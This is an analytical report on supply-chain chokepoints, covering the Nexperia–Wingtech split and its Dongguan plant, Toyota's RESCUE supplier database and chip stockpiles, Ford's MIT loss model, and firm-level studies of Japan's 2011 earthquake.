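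In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung, the customers with the most to gain from a second EUV supplier, agreed to put €1.38 billion into ASML's research and to buy shares in the company. Each needed a working machine soon, and dividing the money between two developers might have produced none. They knew they would depend on a single company and judged this better than waiting.

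## Nexperia's packaging plant, 2025–2026

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese electronics group Wingtech, sells some of the simplest chips on the market. Many are discretes, which contain a single component, such as a diode, which lets current flow in one direction, or a transistor, which works as a switch. Nexperia also makes standard logic chips, which carry out basic operations on signals. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) reports that it ships more than 110 billion parts a year. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) gives its 2025 revenue as $2.04 billion, so the average part sells for less than two cents. In autumn 2025, a shortage of these parts brought several of the world's largest car suppliers within days of stopping production.

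Before the dispute, Nexperia made wafers in Europe and sent them to China for packaging (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026). A packaging plant cuts each wafer into chips, gives each chip metal contacts and a protective housing, and tests it. Nexperia's largest packaging plant is in Dongguan, in southern China.

### How the plant was cut off

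In December 2024 the United States added Wingtech to its entity list, which restricts exports to the companies on it. On 29 September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any company more than 50% owned by a listed one, which included Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia, according to Hazarika (2025), an analyst at S&P Global Mobility. The next day the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, a rarely used law that allows it to block or reverse company decisions. It cited poor governance and the risk that technology would pass to Wingtech. Its order barred Nexperia's companies worldwide from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Hazarika dates the intervention to 13 October, probably because the order was not public until then.

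China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by prohibiting Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts without a licence. On 7 October, in a separate case, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's controlling shareholder, and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. The Dutch headquarters now had legal control of the company, but local managers still ran the plant in Dongguan. The Dutch also had the wafer plants in Hamburg and Manchester, whose wafers Dongguan needed, although a Chinese professor told Reuters that they had "only [taken] over an office building".

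On 26 October the headquarters stopped supplying wafers to Dongguan, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily. Nexperia said it had not stopped shipping wafers altogether and was selling some directly to customers. Each side blamed the other for the shortage. Nexperia accused the Chinese subsidiary of refusing to pay for wafers and of directing customers' payments to unauthorised bank accounts. It also estimated that the subsidiary had enough wafers and finished chips for several months, but outsiders could not check the stocks.

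China announced on 1 November that it would ease the controls, and the Dutch government reversed its decision later that month as a gesture of goodwill, according to Lawfare. The export ban had lasted four weeks. But the Amsterdam court's ruling remained in force, and the two halves of Nexperia did not resume working together. Nexperia described the Chinese measure as a set of exemptions and said the supply chain was still not fully restored.

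### Why buyers missed it

Nexperia looked unimportant when measured by sales. It had about 5% of the world market for automotive silicon discretes by revenue, but a much higher share by number of chips, according to S&P Global. (Nexperia's own figure of 9.8% covers a wider set of markets.) A car built in Europe contains at least 2,000 discrete and standard logic parts, and up to 600 of them could come from Nexperia, according to *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* (Ashar, 2025). At the average price, 600 parts would cost about $11.

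S&P Global Mobility examined teardowns of about 100 vehicles and found dozens to hundreds of Nexperia chips in each. Ashar notes that many are too small to appear in a typical teardown, so teardowns would not have revealed the full dependence on Nexperia.

The chips' low price does not fully explain why buyers lacked alternatives. The German supplier Bosch ordered €200 million ($231 million) worth of Nexperia products a year, according to a person interviewed by Reuters for an account that The Jerusalem Post published in November 2025. That is about 11% of Nexperia's revenue, so Bosch can hardly have overlooked the company, but it still did not have enough alternatives ready. A person at a European carmaker told Reuters that the carmaker did not normally prepare alternatives for such chips because they were cheap and easy to get.

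When Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2018, European regulators did not regard older types of chip as a security concern, according to SOAS China Institute's *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* (2025). In 2023 and 2024, American officials were warning the Dutch about Chinese ownership of the production of these chips.

The concentration was also in packaging, a step that buyers rarely examined. Someone who looked up Nexperia would have found a Dutch company with wafer plants in Germany and Britain, two packaging plants in China, and other packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines. They would have needed the volume at each site to see how much depended on Dongguan.

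Published figures for Dongguan's share of Nexperia's output differ. Wingtech's chair, Yang Mu, said in 2025 that about 80% of Nexperia's finished-product capacity was in mainland China. Hazarika adds "with 70% from Dongguan", which could mean 70% of the total. S&P Global's longer version gives Dongguan 70% of the Chinese share, or 56% of the total (0.7 × 0.8). The head of Nexperia China later told Yicai Global that about 70% of shipments had come from Dongguan.

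Both figures could be right if Dongguan had 56% of capacity but made 70% of shipments by running closer to full capacity than the other plants. Nexperia's plants as a whole would then have been running at no more than 80% of capacity. A simpler explanation is that Dongguan had 70% of the total and the other Chinese packaging plant, at Wuxi, had most of the remaining 10 points. Both numbers come from the Chinese side, which had an interest in stressing the plant's importance. Under either explanation, more than half of Nexperia's output passed through one site.

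The Dongguan plant was therefore only partly hidden. Bosch knew it depended on Nexperia and could have asked where Nexperia packaged its chips. Carmakers further downstream probably knew less, because the chips reached them inside finished control units. Almost everyone failed to foresee that a government might stop exports of such ordinary parts. A map of suppliers would have helped a carmaker find the plant, but not judge how likely an export ban was.

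### Substitutes that were not ready

On 23 October, nearly three weeks into the export ban, Hazarika judged that alternatives were "readily available" from Infineon, Onsemi, ROHM, Renesas and STMicroelectronics. Nexperia's parts meet common industry standards, so a supplier could use another company's version without major redesign. The microcontrollers that ran short in 2021 were harder to replace because substitutes required new software.

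A month later, Reuters gave a much more alarming account, reporting that the suppliers Bosch, Aumovio, ZF and Hella had been days from halting some production when Chinese exports resumed. Bosch had already cut working hours at its factories. This part of the story relies on one unnamed person, and Hella said its supply chain had remained stable, but the production cuts at Nissan and Honda are well documented.

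The need to approve replacement chips explains much of the gap between the two accounts. Two chips with the same specification can perform differently in a vehicle, and chips are often soldered directly onto larger components. After changing a chip, a supplier has to requalify the control unit and check its safety. Hazarika mentions this requirement but treats it as a short-term difficulty. Hella was using already qualified second sources where it could, but a person in the industry told Reuters that testing and approving others could take up to a year.

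The number of different parts made Nexperia harder to replace. Ashar thought a buyer was unlikely to find one company that could replace its whole range, so the buyer might need one source for diodes, another for logic chips and a third for the parts that protect circuits from static electricity. A single missing part is enough to hold up a control unit. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit contains 20 different Nexperia parts, and that each independently has a 95% chance of having an approved replacement. The chance that all 20 have one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

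Competitors also had to make enough chips to replace Nexperia's. If Nexperia supplied 600 of the 2,000 small parts in a car, other companies would have to supply 43% more parts for that car (600 ÷ 1,400), compared with the increase of about 5% that Nexperia's 5% market share suggests. The 43% figure is an upper estimate, since 600 is the most that Ashar expected to find. Panic buying could have made the shortage worse, as it did in 2021.

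Suppliers had little time to solve these problems. Ashar estimated that most had enough stock to last until the end of October, not counting any held by distributors. The export ban lasted about that long. Toyota had told its suppliers to hold several months' worth of chips, which would have given their engineers more time to approve replacements.

Losses were small compared with those in the earlier chip shortage. S&P Global described the effects up to 4 November as modest. DIGITIMES reported that Honda temporarily closed some North American plants or reduced their output, and hoped to return to normal by 24 November. China allowed exports again before the suppliers' stocks ran out, so the small losses do not show that substitution worked. Hazarika was right that other companies made equivalent parts, but these were not readily available to a factory with a few weeks of stock, because approving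 a part might take a year.

In late October Nexperia China resumed sales to some Chinese distributors but required payment in yuan. The Austrian electronics maker Melecs and the American manufacturer Jabil got chips by buying through their Chinese entities, without switching to substitutes. Two people told Reuters that finished chips had piled up in Dongguan because the plant could not process all the yuan payments, but Wingtech denied there was a backlog.

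### How each half replaced the other

After the split, the Chinese half had no wafers from Europe for its packaging plants, and the Dutch half had too little capacity to package its wafers.

Nexperia China began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025. In March 2026 it announced small batches of simple transistors on 12-inch wafers, which it was developing with Chinese manufacturers. Nexperia's European plants had used 6- and 8-inch wafers. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one. The head of Nexperia China said it produced 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips, which allowed the company to cut some prices.

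In August the company announced that it had rebuilt a domestic wafer supply after 330 days of disruption, with complete Chinese supply chains for logic chips and for MOSFETs, transistors that control power, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). The 330 days roughly match the time since the Dutch order of 30 September, but only about 300 days had passed since the wafer halt on 26 October.

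A month after the announcement, the head of Nexperia China told Yicai Global that Dongguan was still recovering and that the three main product lines would have fully domestic supply chains by the end of the year. The company said it had delivered more than 40 billion chips in 11 months. If its plants had previously handled 80% of Nexperia's 110 billion parts a year, they would have delivered about 81 billion in that time. By this estimate, they were working at about half their former rate. Some of the chips may also have been made from old stocks of European wafers. Car suppliers would have to qualify chips from the new wafer lines before using them.

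The Dutch half expanded its packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026), it had installed about 55 billion units of annual capacity by October 2026 and added about 7,000 square metres of production space in Malaysia. If 55 billion is the total for the two countries, it is half of what the whole company used to ship, but more than twice the 22 billion implied by the two countries' former 20% share.

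Nexperia also turned to outside manufacturers, agreeing in September to work with the Indian company Tata Electronics on wafers and packaging. Tata will need time to supply wafers because its plant at Dholera is still only planned, according to IANS's *Nexperia partners Tata Electronics for chip manufacturing after fallout with Chinese parent* (2026). An earlier agreement with the American foundry Polar Semiconductor gives the company another possible source of wafers, but Nexperia's immediate shortage was in packaging.

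In November 2026 Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said the company was "totally oversubscribed". Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) reports his explanation that suppliers and some competitors were moving capacity to products for AI data centres after years of low investment in simple chips. The head of STMicroelectronics also said that foundries and packaging companies were moving away from car and industrial products. This general shortage would have made Nexperia's lost packaging harder to replace even without the dispute.

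The dispute probably added to the excess demand, because customers who wanted chips without any Chinese step were turning to the Dutch half, which had much less packaging capacity than before. Tilger also had a reason to stress strong demand, since court-appointed officials were about to ask investors whether they wanted a stake in the company.

### Losses on both sides

The Dongguan plant was undamaged, so customers' engineers could not restore production by repairing it, as they had at Naka in 2011. Governments could change their policies to allow exports again, but they could not make the plant's managers and the Dutch headquarters resume working together. Buyers therefore could not estimate how long their stock had to last from the condition of the plant.

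The split hurt both companies financially. Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, mostly because it had lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries. Much of this was asset write-downs, and the company still made an operating profit before one-off items. Nexperia (2026) reported revenue of $300.3 million for the first quarter, 42% below the quarterly average for 2024, when the accounts still included the Chinese companies. By the third quarter, revenue had recovered to $389 million. *Wingtech Technology warns of first-half 2026 loss amid control limits at Nexperia* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Wingtech expected a loss for that period because of its restricted control of Nexperia.

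Both halves had a strong reason to become independent, as South Korean chipmakers did after Japan tightened its export controls in 2019. Each new wafer line in China and packaging line in Malaysia makes it harder for one side to stop the other's production, but also duplicates equipment Nexperia already had.

By November 2026 the two sides were fighting in Dutch and Chinese courts. Nexperia was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accused of building a competing supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's search for investors and manufacturing partners. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech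 also said Nexperia officials had proposed leaving it the Chinese companies and giving outside investors control of the rest. The officials denied seeking to divide the company.

Tilger said Nexperia's two halves could still reunite. If they did, the company would have wafer and packaging plants both inside and outside China and would depend much less on Dongguan than it did in 2025. Its customers would benefit only if they had qualified the same parts from both supply chains.

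## How Toyota and Ford searched their own supply chains

After 2011, Toyota and Ford each searched for the suppliers whose loss would hurt them most. Toyota asked its suppliers to name their own suppliers, tier by tier. Ford worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to calculate how much production it would lose if each supplier site stopped. These are two of the best-documented searches by human planners, so they are a useful baseline for judging any claim that software can do better.

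### Toyota's supplier database

A Toyota executive admitted in 2012 that the company's grip on its supply chain had been an "illusion", SCDigest reported. The company wanted to cut its recovery time after a major disaster from six months to two weeks. It started with a list of 1,500 factories and items that it considered essential, according to Just Auto. In 2013 it worked with its tier-1 suppliers and the computer company Fujitsu to develop a much larger database called RESCUE (Reinforce Supply Chain Under Emergency).

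Tier-1 suppliers gathered most of the data for RESCUE, Toyota's supply-chain database. For each item, they collected the names of the companies further upstream and the name and address of each production site, a Toyota spokesperson told Williams in *A stronger supply chain since Fukushima*. RESCUE arranges these records as a tree for each item. For a headlight, Toyota can look up who makes the materials for the lens coating and who makes the lubricant for the rubber pieces, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Toyota searches by company and site after a fire, and by city or prefecture after an earthquake. The database also identifies items that come from only one site.

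By about 2015, RESCUE reached as far as tier 10 for some parts, according to Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Tracking 13,000 Suppliers in Japan*. Toyota's *Five Years On* (2016) puts its coverage at about 6,800 items. *Toyota looks to develop ways to disaster-proof its supply chains*, a 2019 article republished by the Science & Technology Office Tokyo, mentions 400,000 registered parts suppliers. That number probably counts entries, not separate companies, since one company can appear in the supplier trees of many parts.

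The records have gaps. According to a case study by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, Toyota's suppliers can decide how much to disclose and have to update their entries whenever a part or contact person changes. Ted Kawashima of the Japan Auto Parts Industries Association told Schreffler in 2021 that carmakers had improved dramatically but "still don't know 100%" of their supply chains.

Toyota says it now needs half a day to find out how a disaster has affected its suppliers, compared with about two weeks in 2011. When a strong earthquake hit Niigata prefecture in June 2019, the company confirmed within half a day that its parts supply was undamaged (The Japan Times, 2019). After an earthquake off Fukushima in February 2021, Toyota quickly identified the suppliers in the area, but the earthquake disrupted output at some that had not finished preparing alternative production.

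### Second sources for most parts, stocks for chips

By 2019 Toyota had arranged alternatives for most of its parts, according to the Science & Technology Office Tokyo. The company used fewer unique designs and shared equipment specifications among its own plants and its suppliers. Suppliers had to reveal some of their know-how so that others could stand in for them. Many companies would refuse to do this, but Toyota's suppliers had a long tradition of helping each other in emergencies.

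Chips are so hard to make elsewhere that Toyota relied on stockpiles instead. It required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth, depending on how long delivery took, four people told Reuters. Chipmakers, chip traders and parts makers such as Denso kept the stock. Toyota paid for it indirectly, by giving back part of the savings from the price cuts it normally demands from suppliers every year.

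The actual stocks may have been smaller than the requirement. In February 2021 Toyota's chief financial officer, Kenta Kon, said the company had secured one to four months' worth of chips, according to Toyota Times' *An Upward Revision Based on Doing "What We Should Do"* (2021). Reuters (2016) reported that Renesas, one of Toyota's main chipmakers, had said it was not holding extra stock against disasters. Renesas may have started doing so later, or Denso and others may have held its chips.

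### How long Toyota's lead lasted in 2021

Ford and General Motors warned of chip shortages in January 2021. On 10 February, Toyota said it expected no near-term fall in production. Autoblog (2021) reported that Toyota was raising its output for the financial year while Nissan and Honda were cutting theirs.

Toyota's production stayed largely on target until May, according to *How Toyota kept making cars when the chips were down* (Barrett, 2021). By then, GM had cut 278,000 vehicles from its production. Ford had to halve its global production in the second quarter. Toyota expected chip-related closures in Japan to reduce its output by only 20,000 vehicles, less than 1% of a year's production there.

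On August 19, 2021, Toyota announced that it would build about 360,000 fewer vehicles in September than planned, a 40% cut that made it the last major carmaker to reduce output because of the shortage (Rappler, 2021). It suspended 27 of its 28 Japanese assembly lines for at least part of August or September (Toyota, *Adjustments to Domestic Production in August and September*, 2021). Three weeks later it cut another 70,000 vehicles from September and 330,000 from October, and lowered its forecast for the year from 9.3 million to 9 million (Toyota, *Changes to Production Plans for September and October 2021*, 2021).

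The Japan Times (2021) reported that Toyota built 512,765 vehicles in September 2021, 43% below its original plan of 900,000 and 39.1% fewer than a year earlier. Production in Japan fell by 55.3%. Toyota had set a record for the month in 2020, which makes the year-on-year decline look a little worse.

Toyota's lead therefore lasted about four months with almost no losses, and about seven months before it made large cuts of its own.

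### Whether the map or the stocks produced the lead

The stocks probably gave Toyota most of its protection from the chip shortage. Harman, which makes car audio systems and displays, was already short of some chips in November 2020, a person familiar with the company told Reuters. Its agreement with Toyota required it to put Toyota first and keep at least four months' worth of chips. A four-month stock can last much longer if some chips keep arriving. If deliveries cover 60% of what a factory needs, the stock has to supply only the other 40% and lasts ten months.

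Nissan had also built a supplier database after 2011 but still had to cut production early in the shortage, which suggests that having a database was not enough. Its chief operating officer, Ashwani Gupta, told Bloomberg Businessweek that carmakers often did not know the risks in tiers 3 and 4. Nissan's database may have been less complete than Toyota's, so comparing the two companies does not show how much Toyota benefited from mapping its suppliers and how much from holding stock.

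Toyota's map may have helped it decide what to stock. A spokeswoman, Shiori Hashimoto, said that information from suppliers had alerted the company early to the need to stock chips. But Toyota had already learned of that need from the Naka shutdown, two years before it developed RESCUE.

Kon also credited Toyota's practice of giving suppliers dependable production plans for several months ahead, and sometimes a three-year forecast. Toyota talked to chipmakers directly as well as to tier-1 suppliers. Other carmakers had cancelled orders in 2020 and lost their place in the queue, so a customer whose forecasts suppliers trusted may have had an advantage. Reuters' sources added that Toyota understood chips unusually well because it had made its own for three decades.

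Toyota still had to cut production in the autumn, because its stock of chips could not make up for shortages of other parts. "The big impact is from the coronavirus in Vietnam and Malaysia", a Toyota spokesperson said, according to The Truth About Cars' *Chip Shortage Demolishes Toyota Vehicle Production, Pandemic Blamed* (2021). Lockdowns had closed local suppliers there. Toyota knew which region was the problem and looked for replacement parts elsewhere, according to Bloomberg's *Toyota cuts show chip shortage ravages best supply planners*, but it could not get enough in time.

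The chip shortage was also part of the problem that autumn, and it was the only reason Toyota gave for cutting 150,000 vehicles from its February 2022 production plan. Toyota's chip stocks had delayed the damage, but they ran out before the shortage ended.

### How Ford calculated its losses

Ford had more than 50 plants, about 1,400 tier-1 suppliers with 4,400 sites, and as many as ten tiers between itself and its raw materials. Its managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of the tier-1 sites alone would take two or three years and be out of date by the end. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a faster method. Simchi-Levi first proposed it in 2012, and he, Schmidt and Wei set it out in *Harvard Business Review* in 2014.

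The method uses two lengths of time. Time to recover is how long a stopped site needs to return to full output. Time to survive is how long the rest of the chain can keep up production after the site stops. If a site needs 12 weeks to recover and the chain can survive for 3, the carmaker loses 9 weeks of output. If a second source can take over fully at the end of week 5, the loss falls to 2 weeks. If that source can supply only half of what the carmaker needs, the carmaker also loses half of its output in the remaining 7 weeks, for a total loss of 5.5 weeks.

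A real carmaker also has to decide which cars to build with the parts it still has. Simchi-Levi and colleagues used a linear program, a standard method for finding the best value of a total when all the limits are simple sums. In its simplest form, it looks like this:

minimise Σ fⱼlⱼ

subject to:

Σᵢ yᵢⱼ + lⱼ ≥ dⱼt − sⱼ for every vehicle model j

Σⱼ yᵢⱼ ≤ cᵢt for every plant i that is still working

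Here t is the time to recover, lⱼ is the number of vehicles of model j that the company fails to supply, and fⱼ is the profit on each. The first limit requires production (yᵢⱼ) plus lost sales to cover the demand (dⱼ per week) left after the company has used its stock (sⱼ). The second keeps each plant within its capacity (cᵢ per week). A fuller version follows parts through several tiers and limits each product's output by its scarcest part.

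Suppose the stopped site's part goes into two models, each selling 1,000 cars a week, and the three weeks of stock amount to 6,000 parts. Over 12 weeks the carmaker will lose 18,000 sales whatever it does. If one model earns $4,000 per car and the other $1,000, dividing the parts equally loses $45 million in profit. Using them all for the more profitable model loses $36 million, so the program would therefore give it all the parts. Nissan's managers similarly saved scarce parts for their most profitable cars in 2011.

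The computer removes one site at a time, for that site's time to recover, and finds the smallest possible loss. Because it always finds the best response, it may underestimate what a company would lose in the confusion after a real disaster.

### Why the method needs no odds

Nobody can estimate with much confidence how likely a fire is at a particular factory, but Ford could rank its suppliers without knowing this. A 12-week stoppage reduces output by the same number of cars whether a fire, a flood or a bankruptcy causes it, and the possible remedies are often the same too. Planners can therefore calculate the losses first and investigate the dangers only at sites where a stoppage would be expensive.

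They still need some idea of how likely a stoppage is when they decide how much to spend on protection. Protection that costs $1 million a year and prevents a $36 million loss pays for itself only if such a stoppage happens more than once every 36 years on average.

The method also depends on a good estimate of the time to recover, and suppliers tend to be optimistic about this. Ford's planners therefore started with the time to survive, which they could calculate without the suppliers' estimates. If the chain can survive for 20 weeks and a supplier promises to recover in 4, it hardly matters if the supplier needs twice as long. But planners have to question the supplier closely when the chain can survive for only a few days. For many of Ford's suppliers, the time to survive was less than a week.

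Chip plants are particularly easy to misjudge. Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) reports that Simchi-Levi later worked with Denso and found that recovery from a 10-day stoppage at a wafer plant could take 6 to 12 months. The Ford model assumes that a part takes much less time to make than the stoppage lasts. This is reasonable for a stamped bracket, but not for a chip that takes months to make, unless the estimated recovery time includes those months.

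### What Ford found

Simchi-Levi and colleagues examined 4,534 sites. A stoppage at any one of 2,773 of them (61%) would not have reduced Ford's vehicle production, while a stoppage at any one of 408 (9%) would have had a very large effect. Elsewhere they report that 2,600 tier-1 sites had some effect, but the figures above leave only 1,761. The larger number may come from a different run of the model. They disguised Ford's data before publication, so the percentages are better evidence of the general pattern than of Ford's exact exposure.

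The amount Ford spent at a site was a poor guide to the damage its loss would cause. Some of the largest risks came from cheap, ordinary parts, such as a sensor that many vehicles needed. Ford's buyers had given the sensor little attention because they spent so little on it, but after seeing the results they acknowledged the risk and made a plan to reduce it. Ford also found that it had been monitoring more than 400 sites whose loss would hardly have mattered, and that about 1,500 others deserved more attention.

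This improved on watching the biggest suppliers, but Ford was searching mainly among its tier-1 suppliers. Yet Simchi-Levi and colleagues note that the 2011 floods in Thailand had stopped a tier-2 supplier, forcing Ford to halt worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines.

The results could even look reassuring in a diamond structure, where two tier-1 suppliers depend on the same plant. The model may correctly show that Ford can lose either supplier at no cost, but it cannot test the loss of the shared plant if that plant is missing from Ford's records.

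Ford's large production cuts in 2021 are not a fair test of the method, because the researchers removed one site at a time in their analysis, whereas chips were short at almost every supplier that year. The model can simulate several sites stopping together, but someone has to think of that combination first.

### Why companies leave known hubs in place

Finding the cheap sensor was easier than getting a second factory to make it. A buyer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars with a supplier may be able to insist on a backup site, but a buyer of cheap parts has little influence. A few low-cost producers often dominate the market for such parts, so there may be no good alternative supplier either. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest using one standard part in more products, which would make Ford a more important customer and better able to demand two sites. Until the second site opened,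 however, Ford would depend even more on the first.

Some carmakers decided against paying for more protection. Kawashima told Schreffler that many in the Japanese industry thought they could restart fairly quickly after a once-in-a-century disaster, so the extra cost would exceed the benefit.

That decision can be sensible for each company but poor for the group. Suppose four carmakers depend on one plant, which has a 2% chance each year of a stoppage that would cost each of them $200 million. Each carmaker's expected loss is $4 million a year. A second plant would cost $10 million a year and protect all four, saving them a total of $16 million. No carmaker will pay $10 million to save itself $4 million, and each would prefer the others to pay. Telling all four that they depend on the same plant does not change this, but it would allow them to negotiate a way to share the cost.

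A company has more reason to pay for protection that it doesn't have to share with competitors. Toyota's suppliers reserved their chip stocks for Toyota's orders, but a second chip plant would probably have sold to other companies too.

*Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models a related problem in which each firm needs several specialised inputs and has several possible suppliers for each. A firm can spend money to raise the probability that each of its links to a supplier works. If its suppliers are very reliable, it can free-ride on their efforts by spending less on its own links. The model has the same gap between what is best for one firm and what is best for the whole network, although it does not include a second source shared by several competitors.

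If r is the chance that a supplier can produce and x is the chance that the link to it works, a firm that needs m inputs and has n possible suppliers for each can produce with probability

(1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

The result becomes r for the next tier downstream, so small weaknesses accumulate. Suppose each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each. After ten tiers, a firm at the end of the chain can produce 87% of the time if each link works 85% of the time. If each link works 80% of the time, the figure falls to 42%.

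As chains get longer, this decline becomes a sudden drop. Elliott and colleagues show that, over a range of costs and profits, firms spend just enough to leave the network at the edge of that drop, where a small general shock can stop most production. A planner acting for everyone would never choose that point. The firms in the model already know how likely their links are to fail, so better information about those risks would not make them spend more.

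## Firm-by-firm records of Japan and Hungary

Toyota and Ford each looked for hubs among their own suppliers. A few databases record who supplies whom among most of the firms in a country, so they include competitors that unknowingly share a supplier. Economists have used a Japanese credit agency's records to trace the damage from the 2011 earthquake. Others have used Hungarian tax records to estimate how much national output each firm's failure would put at risk.

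### Following the earthquake from firm to firm

Tokyo Shoko Research, a credit agency, asks firms to name their suppliers and customers when the firms order credit reports or try to qualify as suppliers. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) uses these records, which cover roughly half of Japan's firms and almost all of those with more than five employees. A firm can list only 24 suppliers and 24 customers, but the researchers found many of the missing links in other firms' lists. The average firm had five suppliers, while the 100 firms with the most suppliers had more than 4,000 each.

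The earthquake was a good test because it was unexpected and did most of its damage in one region. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, and their mix of industries was similar to the country's. The researchers identified 20,861 firms headquartered in 41 municipalities that the government had declared disaster areas. They then counted how many supply links separated other firms from these. A customer of a disaster-area firm was one link downstream, that customer's customers were two links downstream, and so on. They counted suppliers upstream in the same way.

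Damaged roads could also have hurt nearby firms, so the researchers left out every firm based in the four prefectures. They compared the sales growth of the remaining firms with that of firms in the same industry and prefecture that were at least five links from the disaster area. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, for the year after the earthquake.

| Links from the disaster area | Downstream firms | Upstream firms |
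|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| 2 | −2.8 | −2.1 |
| 3 | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| 4 | −2.1 | −1.0 |

Several checks support the view that the damage spread through supply links. The groups had not differed significantly in the year before the earthquake. Western Japan runs on a different electrical frequency and had no serious power shortages, yet direct customers there still fell 4.3 points behind. When the researchers replaced the real links with random ones, the effect disappeared.

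The records place each company at its headquarters, so some of the "customers" may have had damaged plants of their own. Among firms with only one plant, the loss for direct customers was 2.3 points, which suggests that the main estimate is somewhat too high. Using headquarters locations can also hide a damaged supplier. Renesas had the best-known stoppage of 2011, but the study did not count it as a disaster-area firm because its head office was near Tokyo and its Naka chip plant was in Ibaraki prefecture, outside the study's disaster area.

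### How much output Japan lost

Economic growth in the four prefectures fell from 0.7% to −1.5%, a drop of 2.2 points. Because they make up 4.6% of Japan's economy, that drop accounts for only about 0.1 point of lost national growth. Japan's growth fell by about 0.4 points, from 2.6% to 2.2%.

To estimate how much of this came from the earthquake, Carvalho and colleagues built a model in which each firm combines labour and equipment with inputs from its suppliers. They assumed that firms in the disaster area lost 32.5% of their buildings and equipment, the midpoint of a range based on government estimates. In the model, the disaster lowered national growth by 0.47 percentage points. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the loss would have been 0.21 percentage points, so these links more than doubled it.

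The model's estimate is close to the actual decline, but this is only weak evidence for the model, since growth changes from year to year for many other reasons. The model also treats all suppliers as equally easy to replace, so it can estimate the average damage from thousands of disrupted suppliers but cannot identify the few that nobody could replace.

The researchers also used the model to estimate the damage from a major earthquake in the Tokai region, one of Japan's main manufacturing centres. National growth would fall by 0.48 points if the earthquake damaged only the places with at least a 50% chance of very strong shaking within 30 years, and by 2.17 points if it damaged every place with at least a 10% chance. These odds apply to each place separately, so the chance of one earthquake striking all of them could be well below 10%.

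### Why another study found no loss

The estimated loss for direct customers changed a great deal as the research developed. In an early version, Carvalho, Nirei and Saito found no significant loss for firms with suppliers in the tsunami-hit areas. By 2017 the estimate was 2 points (Kordunsky 2017, *After the Quake, an Outsized Hit to the Japanese Economy*), and the published figure is almost twice as large. The choice of disaster area probably does not explain the change, because the published study also found a loss of 4.2 points using only the flooded areas.

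In *How Do Firms Respond to Supply Chain Disruptions?*, Kawakubo and Suzuki (2024) used the same credit agency's data for 2007–2018. They compared buyers outside the disaster area that had suppliers inside it with those that did not, and found no significant difference in sales, employment, investment, profit or productivity after the earthquake.

Kawakubo and Suzuki suggest that their results may differ because their sample was limited to firms with at least 50 employees, which may have been better able to cope. They also report that including firms that answered the agency's survey late adds about 25% more data, and that they still found no loss with these firms included.

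The choice of control group may also matter. Carvalho and colleagues used firms at least five links from the disaster area. Kawakubo and Suzuki's control firms had no direct supplier there, but many were probably customers of firms that did. By Carvalho and colleagues' estimates, firms two to four links downstream lost 2.1 to 2.8 points. Compared with those firms, direct customers would be only 1.0 to 1.7 points behind, which is harder to detect. The two studies may therefore be more compatible than they look, although the difference in control groups would not explain the early version's result.

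Kawakubo and Suzuki did find significant sales losses among buyers with long-standing suppliers in the disaster area. They conclude that firms protected themselves by switching suppliers quickly. But firms may keep a supplier for many years because it makes something that others cannot, and those buyers may have had no other supplier to switch to.

### How buyers changed their suppliers

Buyers with suppliers in the disaster area shifted to suppliers elsewhere and did not return. The share of their suppliers outside the area was still rising in 2018, when the area had largely recovered. An earlier paper, *Supply Chain Dynamics and Resilience of the Economy during a Crisis* (Kawakubo and Suzuki, 2022), found that more productive firms changed their suppliers more actively.

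From 2011 to 2018, the affected buyers had about 20% more suppliers within 50 km of their headquarters than comparable firms. Many of the suppliers they added were nearby, and they dropped old ones at about the normal rate. A nearby supplier is easier to monitor and help, but the same earthquake can stop both it and its customer. Kawakubo and Suzuki found that buyers did not take earthquake risk into account in these changes.

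These studies counted only direct suppliers, so they could not show whether a buyer's new suppliers shared a plant further upstream.

### Inputs that firms could not replace

A stoppage can also hurt a customer's other suppliers. A carmaker that cannot get chips, for example, also stops ordering seats. Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Barrot and Sauvagnat used natural disasters in the United States to trace losses among large listed companies. Damaged suppliers caused substantial output losses at their direct customers. The customers' other suppliers lost output too, but only when the damaged supplier made a specialised input that was hard to replace.

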